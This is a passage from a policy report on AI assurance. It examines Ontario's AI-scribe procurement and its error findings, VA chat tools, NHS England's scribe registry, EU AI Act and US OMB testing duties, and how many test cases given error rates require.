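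These figures come from organisations promoting the tools. "Up to" three minutes is a maximum, and the VA's figure is an estimate. An emergency department may also see more patients per shift for other reasons, such as extra staff. A trial that assigned scribes to doctors at random would rule out most of those reasons. The figures also measure only time, so they don't show whether doctors are less exhausted or the notes are accurate.

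### How Ontario scored its scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 AI scribe vendors for an arrangement that began in April 2025. Doctors and other health providers can buy from these vendors or from others. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, May 2026) reviews the procurement process.

Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, including security controls and comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then sent all of them the same two simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own systems and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from two health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, compared with the recordings. They found at least one type of error in the notes from every approved vendor:

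- Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information or additions to the treatment plan. Some notes said there were "no masses found" or that the patient was anxious, though nobody in the recording had discussed either. Others added blood tests or a referral for therapy.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

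These figures count products, not notes, so they do not mean that 60 per cent of notes name the wrong drug. All the vendors had the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could have caused errors in many of the products. Two recordings are also too few to show that a product is safe. A scribe that makes a serious error in one note in ten would still produce two notes with no serious errors 81 per cent of the time.

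The test could still reveal a bad product, because the conditions favoured the vendors and the errors were in notes they had chosen to submit. The vendors worked out of the evaluators' sight and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes. They could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note, or edited it.

None of these errors could disqualify a vendor on its own. Supply Ontario scored bids out of 530, with a pass mark of 371 and no minimum for any criterion.

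| Criterion | Maximum | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

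A vendor that scored zero for accuracy because its notes were useless would still pass if it matched the average on everything else. It would score 393, which is 22 points above the passing score of 371. The auditors point out that a bidder could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still be approved. It would need 371 of the remaining 407 points. A vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario could also reach 371, but only with full marks for everything else.

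The evaluation was local, since the people who marked the notes worked with the buyer. They were qualified and found serious faults, but under the scoring system, their findings had almost no effect on the decision.

Supply Ontario also relied on vendors' word about security. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certificate, and five supplied no assessments of privacy risks and security threats. All of them declared that they had the documents. *If AI scribes were the test run*, a Healthy Debate article by doctors who use scribes, describes this reliance on vendors' own reports as a more significant finding than the invented text.

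Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the declarations in the first stage and the points in the second were adequate together. It agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases to emphasise security and privacy, but its reply did not mention accuracy. It will require vendors to submit results of bias tests and will "consider" live demonstrations. Its scribe contracts now require a security audit report every year. It did not promise to retest the 20 approved products.

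A working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 and that the technology is changing quickly. Today's versions may well be better, and Supply Ontario could easily test this by sending the vendors two new recordings. According to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, more than 5,000 physicians take part in the programme and nobody has reported harm to a patient.

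### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs one of the country's largest health systems, lets staff enter patients' information into two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, published a warning about the tools on 15 January 2026, before finishing its full review. The memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. An informal partnership between a three-person AI institute and the department's chief AI officer led the work on generative AI. Neither coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the tools.

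The full review, VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. It found that the VA had classed a separate AI scribe, then in a pilot, as "high-impact", a label that triggers the federal government's minimum practices, including a test before deployment. The VA had not given the chat tools the same label, although staff used them for much the same work. Of the 135 prompts (written instructions for the tools) that staff had shared on an internal site, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes. Doctors could therefore use the chat tools to write notes similar to the scribe's, but the rules did not require the VA to test the chat tools first.

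VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and said users were responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text rather than finding existing pages. The leaders were also following guidance from the White House budget office, which had told agencies to remove unnecessary obstacles to AI. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The same guidance requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, and the inspectors thought the VA had neglected them.

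VA staff file about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses a year. The inspectors searched them for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and medical records do not show which text an AI tool wrote. If a chat tool left an allergy out of a summary and a doctor then prescribed the wrong drug, staff would probably report a medication error. The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision. The lack of reported harm in Ontario should be treated with the same caution.

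The VA has since given the patient safety centre a seat on its AI assessment committee. The centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, which the VA shares with the military health service, and to train staff to recognise such errors. The department agreed with the inspectors' three recommendations, though with the first only "in principle". It promised guidance requiring performance tests before chat tools are used in care, monitoring afterwards and penalties for misuse. The target date is April 2027, 15 months after the warning, and the reply mentions no limit on clinical use until then. Meanwhile, the VA has turned on web search in Copilot Chat, so a test from 2025 would have covered a different version of the tool.

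### England's standards and its list of suppliers

NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. It told hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and meet the DCB0160 safety standard, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). DCB0160 requires the hospital to list what could go wrong and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use there. The supplier must meet a matching standard, DCB0129, for the product itself.

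Two months later, many NHS organisations were still using non-compliant products, often as free trials, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*. Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, told them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with the suppliers. In a letter quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*, he warned that local trusts, practices or individual clinicians would be liable for using such products. Any product that summarised consultations had to be registered at least as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, according to SSLMCs' summary for family doctors.

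NHS England then set up a national registry of suppliers. Price-Forbes called it a "tactical response" to the health service's use of scribes, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) reported that the first list, in January 2026, had 19 suppliers. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* had 30.

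NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026) sets out an application process that relies heavily on suppliers' own evidence. A procurement hub reviews each application within two weeks. The table combines the registry's requirements with those in the guidance.

| Check | Who produces the evidence | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's safety standard, DCB0129 | Supplier | Hospital makes sure the supplier has completed it |
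| Hospital's safety standard, DCB0160 | Hospital | Hospital |
| Class I device registration | Supplier, which certifies itself | Hub checks for proof of registration |
| Assessment of security, data protection and other technical standards | Supplier, with any certificates required | Hub checks that it is complete |
| Document on accuracy, limits and bias | Supplier | Hub checks that it is complete |
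| Evidence of benefit in the NHS | Supplier, for example in case studies | Hub checks that it is complete |
| Demonstration of each feature | Supplier, in recorded videos of up to three minutes | Hub watches them and gives feedback |
| Accuracy in use | Supplier and hospital, separately | Hospital |

Almost all the information available before purchase therefore comes from the supplier's own declarations. The hub can reject a supplier for a missing document, but it has no accuracy threshold to apply. NHS England says openly that it does not endorse the listed suppliers and that it leaves all assurance to local organisations. Ontario at least gave every vendor the same recordings.

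Ontario's auditors cited England as a model because hospitals there could use only products "assessed for safety and compliance" through registration as Class I devices. The auditors gave registration too much credit, because suppliers certify Class I products themselves. Certification by an outside body is required only from the next class up, IIa.

Even that requirement is now in doubt. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under it, a scribe that only transcribes and summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but one that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself is. NHS England had said in earlier guidance that a product using generative AI to summarise would probably count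 as a device.

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states in its instructions, labels and advertising. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes that work identically. Only the one whose maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is a device, because the other's maker claims only that it summarises consultations. The rule discourages extravagant claims, but a wrong drug name in the note is equally dangerous whichever scribe wrote it.

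The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that a scribe does more than take dictation, because it selects what is important enough to include in the note. The college expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on doctors and trusts. The MHRA reasons that a summary which adds nothing to the conversation leaves the medical judgement to the clinician. That fairly describes a correct summary, but nine of the products in Ontario added information nobody had mentioned.

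It is unclear how far the decision changes the registry. According to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, suppliers will generally still need device registration to be listed. If so, NHS England is asking for a registration that the regulator thinks many of these products do not need.

Hospitals still have some useful duties. NHS England limits pilots to four months and does not allow hospitals to use them to avoid the standards, which should stop free trials from becoming permanent unnoticed. Hospitals must also collect their own data on accuracy instead of relying on the supplier's. On the day of the MHRA's decision, NHS England and the MHRA sent trusts a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), telling boards to get contractual rights to audit products and deal with poor performance, including when a supplier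 updates the AI model. A hospital that does all this has a real chance of catching a bad product. But the NHS's planning framework also directs hospitals to deploy scribes "at pace", and each hospital has to devise its own test of products that dozens of others are also buying.

### Can the clinician's review catch the errors?

All three buyers depend on the clinician to correct the draft. This is a better safeguard here than in many other uses of AI, because the doctor took part in the conversation, usually a few minutes earlier, and knows which drug she prescribed. A targeting officer looking at an old database entry has no such memory.

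The VA's inspectors cite a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues in which AI-written clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5 per cent. The researchers classed 44 per cent of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. As a rough estimate, if the 1.5 per cent rate applies to each sentence, errors are independent and a note has 20 sentences, about one note in eight would contain a major hallucination. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would have about three such notes to correct. If she caught nine out of ten, one would enter the records about every three working days.

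Omissions are harder to spot, as with the document search at Diablo Canyon. In Asgari's study, the tool left out 3.5 per cent of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 per cent of those omissions were major. On similar assumptions, the notes for about one consultation in nine would leave out something important. If the doctor noticed only half of these omissions, more than one a day would go uncorrected. The rates at which doctors notice errors are invented, and real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would mean fewer faulty notes with more errors in each. Doctors also forget things when they write their own notes, but the Ontario auditors describe no comparison between those notes and AI-generated ones.

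Review also takes some of the time the scribe is supposed to save. Checking every line against the transcript may save a doctor no time at all, so the biggest savings go to doctors who glance at the note and sign it. After a few hundred good notes, a doctor may also fall into automation bias, as some of Central Command's staff apparently did with Maven. Doctors quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that the MHRA expects them to judge the accuracy of products without training in how to do so.

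Doctors' checks are even weaker when a chat tool summarises years of records they have not read. The VA's inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interviews and documents for their review, then checked its output against the originals. This is the right approach, but doctors with patients waiting rarely have time for it.

The MHRA tells medical device makers to reduce risks through design first and treats warnings as the weakest protection. Telling doctors to check the note is close to a warning. A better-designed scribe could link each sentence to the part of the conversation it came from, or highlight drugs and doses for separate confirmation. Ontario's auditors recommended that scribes make doctors confirm they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether this is feasible. A confirmation button would establish who was responsible, but a doctor can press it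 without reading the note.

Hospitals could measure how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted notes. For example, a hospital could have 20 doctors each hold five consultations with actors and then review the draft notes, each containing one planted error. Half the errors would be invented details and half would be omissions. The hospital could use the 100 notes to estimate what share of each kind doctors catch. The result would be an upper limit, because doctors who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual.

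## Two legal duties to test before use, and their exceptions

Ontario's scoring rules allowed the province to approve an AI scribe whose notes were useless. The European Union and the US government require some AI systems to be tested before anyone relies on them. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts this duty mainly on the company that supplies the system, which it calls the provider. The US rule is M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It puts the duty on the federal agency that uses the system, so it does not bind a private hospital or power company.

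### Energy systems under the AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Many vendors left performance results out of their GovAI FactSheets. In Europe, it would be illegal to leave them out of the instructions for a high-risk system. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the provider also decides what counts as a pass.

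A system can be high-risk for two reasons. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

Energy comes under Annex III, which covers AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

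A document search tool like the one at Diablo Canyon would probably fall outside this definition. The model that recommends fuel settings for a gas turbine is harder to classify. Its vendor would presumably call it an optimiser. But according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, such a label does not count under the European Commission's draft guidelines if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard. The vendor could reply that the turbine's separate protection system would shut it down before a hazard arose.

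It is also unclear whether all AI that controls a power grid counts as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. AI that disconnects an overloaded line fits this description, but AI that balances supply and demand all day may not, because the grid needs it to function. Failure of the balancing system could still black out a city, and the definition's second test, whether a failure would endanger people, suggests that both systems should count. A vendor could nevertheless try to use the preamble to argue that the high-risk duties don't apply to its balancing system.

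A provider can also declare that an Annex III system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but data-protection authorities objected and lawmakers kept it in a simpler form. The draft guidelines treat a system made up of several AI agents as a whole, so the vendor of a tool like CAISO's Genie could not claim this exception on the grounds that one of its agents only checks dates.

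### Why most providers may assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a "conformity assessment", a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of Annex III systems do this themselves unless the system is biometric, such as one that recognises faces. The provider of a grid controller therefore reviews its own test results and technical file, then signs a declaration that it complies.

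According to the preamble, the EU limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with these other uses of AI. The amendment keeps this limit. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems on its list of the kinds of AI that outside assessors may apply to assess.

This is vendor self-evaluation, but the vendor risks more than one that fills in a voluntary form, because authorities can demand the technical file and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But they would normally check only after the product was on sale, and perhaps only after something had gone wrong.

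The utility that buys the controller must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. The Act does not require the utility to test it before use.

### When a medical device needs an outside assessor

The EU's medical device law sets the assessment procedure for AI medical devices and sorts them into classes by risk. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. From that class up, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The same assessment also covers the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. A class I device generally needs no outside assessor, so AI in it is not high-risk under Annex I.

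The notified body mostly examines the manufacturer's documents and quality system. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and if the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own. If it refuses the certificate, the manufacturer cannot sell the device. None of the outside bodies that looked at Neutron, Maven or the Epic Sepsis Model had that power. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, so the body has the same awkward incentive as the auditors Brundage and colleagues worry about.

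Assessors who know both medicine and AI may be scarce. Under the amendment, existing notified bodies can assess high-risk AI in devices for a time if they have passed checks on their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

In some other industries, a manufacturer that follows official technical standards can avoid outside assessment, and the amendment confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not remove this option. Medical device law does not offer it for devices in class IIa or above. But manufacturers may get relief from some of the AI Act's requirements, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, so that the matching duties in the Act can be limited.

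### Why the Act exempts armed forces

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who made the system or who uses it. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a border police force, the army's use is exempt but the police force's use has to comply with the Act.

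The preamble gives two reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU has limited power to regulate it. The preamble also calls international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The first reason is a constitutional limit that lawmakers could not ignore when writing the Act. The second is a weaker reason not to require testing. International law obliges commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, but the United Nations mission could apply that duty to the Minab strike only after it happened. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires all EU members to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but each state carries out its own review. Neither duty requires an army to let an outsider measure how often a targeting aid is wrong. An EU member could still adopt such a requirement for its own forces.

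### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The amendment took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Type of system | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Safety components in electricity supply; triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, and their safety components | Medical devices in class IIa or higher | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

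Machinery is now under separate rules. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These could cover AI built into a power plant's machinery.

The European Union justifies the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the Act, but the standards were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce it. Keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. The argument is strongest for systems that providers assess themselves. Without a standard, each vendor of grid software would have had to decide how much testing was enough, and buyers could not have compared the vendors' declarations.

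The Commission originally wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Paul, Weiss thinks fixed dates give businesses more certainty.

One argument against the delay is that hospitals and utilities go without protection because public authorities and standards bodies missed their own deadlines. The delay also let down companies that had prepared for August 2026, since they paid for compliance that their rivals could postpone.

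The delay's most lasting harm comes from the rule for products already on sale. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that reached the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that selling one unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A vendor could sell one grid controller in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the duties. Under the original timetable, it would have had to make that first sale by August 2026. The vendor also has a reason to leave a flawed design alone, because a significant improvement would end the exemption.

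Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when the product first went on sale. A private utility has no such deadline to rely on, but it can write the Act's requirements into its own contract.

The delay matters less for medical devices, because medical device law already requires outside assessment from class IIa upwards. But until August 2028, the assessor does not have to apply the AI Act's additional requirements on matters such as training data and human oversight.

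### What US agencies must do before using high-impact AI

M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, or critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having someone sign off. But an official can still argue that the AI's output was only a minor factor in the decision.

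OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis and risk assessment, and the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. An official who decides that one of these uses is not high-impact must put the decision in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it.

For example, a hospital run by Veterans Affairs (VA) might want a tool that decides how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. It would have to take these steps:

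1. It tests the tool in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If it has no access to the model or its data, it can send in old cases and observe the answers, or give the vendor a set of test records and get the results back.
2. It writes an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefit with the present process and covers costs, the quality of the data and effects on patients' rights.
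3. A reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the tool looks for gaps in the assessment.
4. An official reads the reviewer's comments and signs to accept the risk.
5. Once the tool is in use, the hospital monitors it for errors and for changes in the system or its patients. It must also train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, give patients a way to appeal.

If the hospital skips these steps, it must safely stop using the tool, so M-25-21 has more force than the voluntary guide on industrial control systems. But OMB sets no minimum level of performance, and the reviewer can comment but not veto. If the tool missed a third of urgent cases, the hospital could report this accurately and the official could still sign. OMB tells agencies to stop using AI when they cannot reduce its risks properly, but each agency decides whether its own AI meets that condition.

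Only the chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must explain in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad enough to cover an urgent deadline. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it and publish a summary. These safeguards are much better than those for the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which does not have to publish its waivers. But the chief AI officer has a similar conflict of interest to the Pentagon's AI office, because OMB also gives the officer the job of promoting AI.

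Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. The agency should still follow the requirements where practicable and let people opt out where possible. OMB sets no maximum length, whereas NHS England limits scribe pilots to four months.

### The national security exclusion

M-25-21 formally applies to the military departments as well as civilian agencies, so an Army hospital would have to test a diagnostic tool just as a VA hospital would. The memo excludes AI used as a component of a national security system. By law, that term includes systems that are used to command military forces, form part of a weapon or are critical to a military mission, but not routine administrative software such as payroll. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements altogether.

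The exclusion for national security systems takes a targeting aid out of OMB's memorandum. This is odd, because OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes attacks that could cause significant injury, which suggests that a targeting aid would need a test before deployment. OMB explains that other policies govern these systems, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Since June 2026 those policies have included NSPM-11, which requires testing but sets no pass mark.

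### What the purchasing memorandum adds

OMB issued a companion memo the same day, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to older contracts that agencies have extended since then. It has the same exclusion for national security systems.

M-25-22 requires agencies to test the products on offer while they evaluate proposals, before they choose a vendor. The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study, by contrast, usually had to agree to pay before they could test. But M-25-22 requires testing only "to the greatest extent practicable", so a hurried agency can avoid it if it can say that testing was impracticable.

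The contract must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly once it is in use, for example every quarter. The agency must choose the test data, which should closely resemble real-use data and be hidden from the vendor. The vendor must provide enough access and time for testing. This would prevent the kind of refusal that left some cities without basic performance information.

OMB calls these tests "independent evaluations", but the buyer runs them, so they are local rather than external. An agency may even let the vendor do the testing, if the agency oversees it closely and gets results detailed enough to reproduce where practicable. Vendor testing is in tension with the rule that the vendor should not see the test data, and M-25-21 likewise allows an agency to send test records to the vendor. An agency could reconcile the two by withholding a second set of records from the vendor.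 A product tuned to the first set would then do noticeably worse on the second.

OMB only encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider asking vendors for notice of new AI features. Contracts must not stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but M-25-22 doesn't require the agency to publish them, so a private hospital considering the same product may never learn of them.

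The memorandum does not cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, unless people use them mainly for the AI. How people use a product can change after a vendor adds a feature, so the memorandum could come to cover it without any new purchase.

Agencies may also find it hard to apply the two memoranda together. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has found that agencies and vendors can struggle to tell when in a purchase they should assess the risks.

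### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met the requirements. M-25-21 provides no procedure for extending that date. An agency that was not ready had to stop using the system, obtain a waiver, or run the system as a genuine pilot.

There seems to be no published government-wide count of the high-impact uses agencies declared or the waivers they granted, and no government-wide audit of compliance. Someone could compile at least a partial count, because each agency must publish summaries of its waivers and of its decisions that a listed use is not high-impact, or state that it has none. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from that.

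Even a complete count of waivers could mislead, because an agency needs no waiver for a system it has never labelled high-impact, such as the VA's chat tools. A small number of waivers might mean that agencies had complied or that they had classified few systems as high-impact. To tell the difference, auditors would have to examine what staff do with the unlabelled systems.

### Three systems under both sets of rules

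The table applies the rules to a targeting aid for an army, a controller that disconnects overloaded power lines, and a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It assumes that each is new, that the EU duties have started to apply and that the triage tool is a medical device in class IIa or higher. "Outside" means outside both the vendor and the buyer.

| System | Who checks it under the AI Act | Outside test required in the EU? | Who checks it under M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Outside test required in the US? |
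|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting aid | Nobody, because of the military exemption | No | Nobody, because of the national security exclusion | No |
| Grid controller | The provider | No | The agency, if a federal power agency uses it | No |
| Triage tool | The provider and a notified body | Outside assessment, yes; outside testing only if the provider's tests are inadequate | The agency, if a federal hospital uses it | No |

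In the US, whether the controller must be tested depends on who owns the grid. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, would have to test it. PG&E and CAISO would not have to, since neither is a federal agency. Under the AI Act, a provider has the same duties whether it sells to a state-owned grid company or a private one.

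Most US hospitals are not federal, so an AI triage tool they bought would face outside scrutiny only if the FDA treated it as a medical device and enforced its rules.

Under EU law, whether the triage tool needs outside assessment depends on what its maker says it is for. If the maker presents it as a guide to treatment, it is a medical device and needs the notified body's certificate. If the maker claims only that it puts the waiting list in order, it may not count as a device. It would still be high-risk, because Annex III separately lists the triage of emergency patients, but the maker could then assess it without any outsider. Under the amendment, the maker of a tool that falls into both groups must follow the procedure for medical devices. That rule applies only if the tool counts as a device, so a maker that wants to avoid an outside assessor has a reason to describe its product modestly.

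## Assurance requirements that fit a short timeline

The EU's AI Act and the US government's purchasing rules require tests of some systems but leave the pass mark to whoever runs the tests. A buyer with 30 days therefore has to decide how many cases to check and how many errors to accept. A month is long enough to check some safety claims but far too short for others.

### What testing can show in 30 days

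Suppose a system makes a serious error in one case in 100. If a tester checks one case at random, the chance of finding no error is 0.99. The chance of finding none in n cases is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The tester wants n to be large enough that a system this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through without an error:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

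If a tester runs 299 cases and finds no serious errors, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the serious error rate is below 1 in 100. The probability that the system is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, so it may not be 95 per cent. For any other error rate p, the number of cases needed is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up, or roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small.

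| Claim about serious errors | Cases needed, with no serious error | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

Ten reviewers can do 250 hours of work in just over three days, so they can check the first two claims within a month if someone has collected the cases beforehand. Checking the third would take about 140 people a year.

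The assumed five minutes per case may be enough to compare a short summary with its source, but it is too little to check an AI agent's work. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that a tester has to look at every step an agent took, because it can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake on the way. At half an hour each, 2,995 cases would take about 1,500 hours.

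Software can check the system's output if each case has a known answer. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes draft guidance on such automated benchmarks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These benchmarks work best on structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less well where people work with the system. Automation would remove most of the reviewing time, but the tester would still have to find three million different cases.

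Staged use doesn't solve this problem either. A hospital group with 2,000 consultations a day would need about four years to collect three million, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. Staged use is a good way to move from demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 100 to demonstrating 1 in 1,000. For much rarer failures, the buyer needs a separate layer of protection, such as the system that shuts down a gas turbine at fixed limits. If the AI fails once in 1,000 cases and the protection misses one in 1,000 of those failures, both fail once in a million cases. The buyer can test each layer to the 1 in 1,000 level with 2,995 cases. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, so a tired reviewer who trusts the AI can't serve as the second layer.

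#### The conditions behind the numbers

The cases must be independent. If 299 summaries come from only 30 incidents, and the system gets either all or none of the summaries of each incident right, the tester has only 30 independent cases. With no errors in 30 cases, the true error rate could still be more than 9 per cent.

The test cases must also represent the work the system will do. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The buyer needs the figure for the wider population. Even a representative sample can hide a weakness in a small group. If one consultation in 20 involves an interpreter, a sample of 299 contains about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 is compatible with an error rate of 18 per cent.

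Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good systems. A system that makes a serious error in 1 case in 1,000, a tenth of the rate in the table's first claim, would still fail the 299-case test about a quarter of the time. The tester can avoid this by checking more cases and allowing a few errors. A test of 628 cases that allows up to two errors gives the same confidence, and the good system would pass it 97 per cent of the time.

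The tester must set these rules before seeing any results and count every attempt. If a vendor submits 12 versions that each make a serious error in 1 case in 100, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one gets through 299 cases without such an error. Ontario's scribe vendors had a similar opportunity with their two recordings.

### Tests that many buyers share

A shared test catches faults that a product has everywhere, such as a scribe that confuses drug names. The cost per buyer can be very low. Suppose Ontario replaced its two recordings with 299, at $300 each for actors and a script, and paid reviewers $100 an hour to check the notes from all 20 products. The whole test would cost about $140,000, or less than $30 for each of the 5,000 physicians in the programme. (The prices are invented, but they could be several times higher without changing the conclusion.)

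The US government has started to build something similar. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports a partnership announced in March 2026 between NIST's testing centre and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies. The centre was to help GSA choose benchmarks and test models in real federal work. They also planned to write checklists that other agencies could adopt. GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it would publish the assessments. If it keeps them private, a city or hospital that wants the same model will have to assess it from scratch.

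Shared tests lose their value if vendors see the questions, because vendors can tune their products to them. NIST seems to have planned for this with its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform it unveiled in July that will grade models in select areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Shared tests also can't cover local differences, so a hospital that has trained Epic's sepsis model on its own records, for example, still needs its own check.

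### Silent trials and limited release

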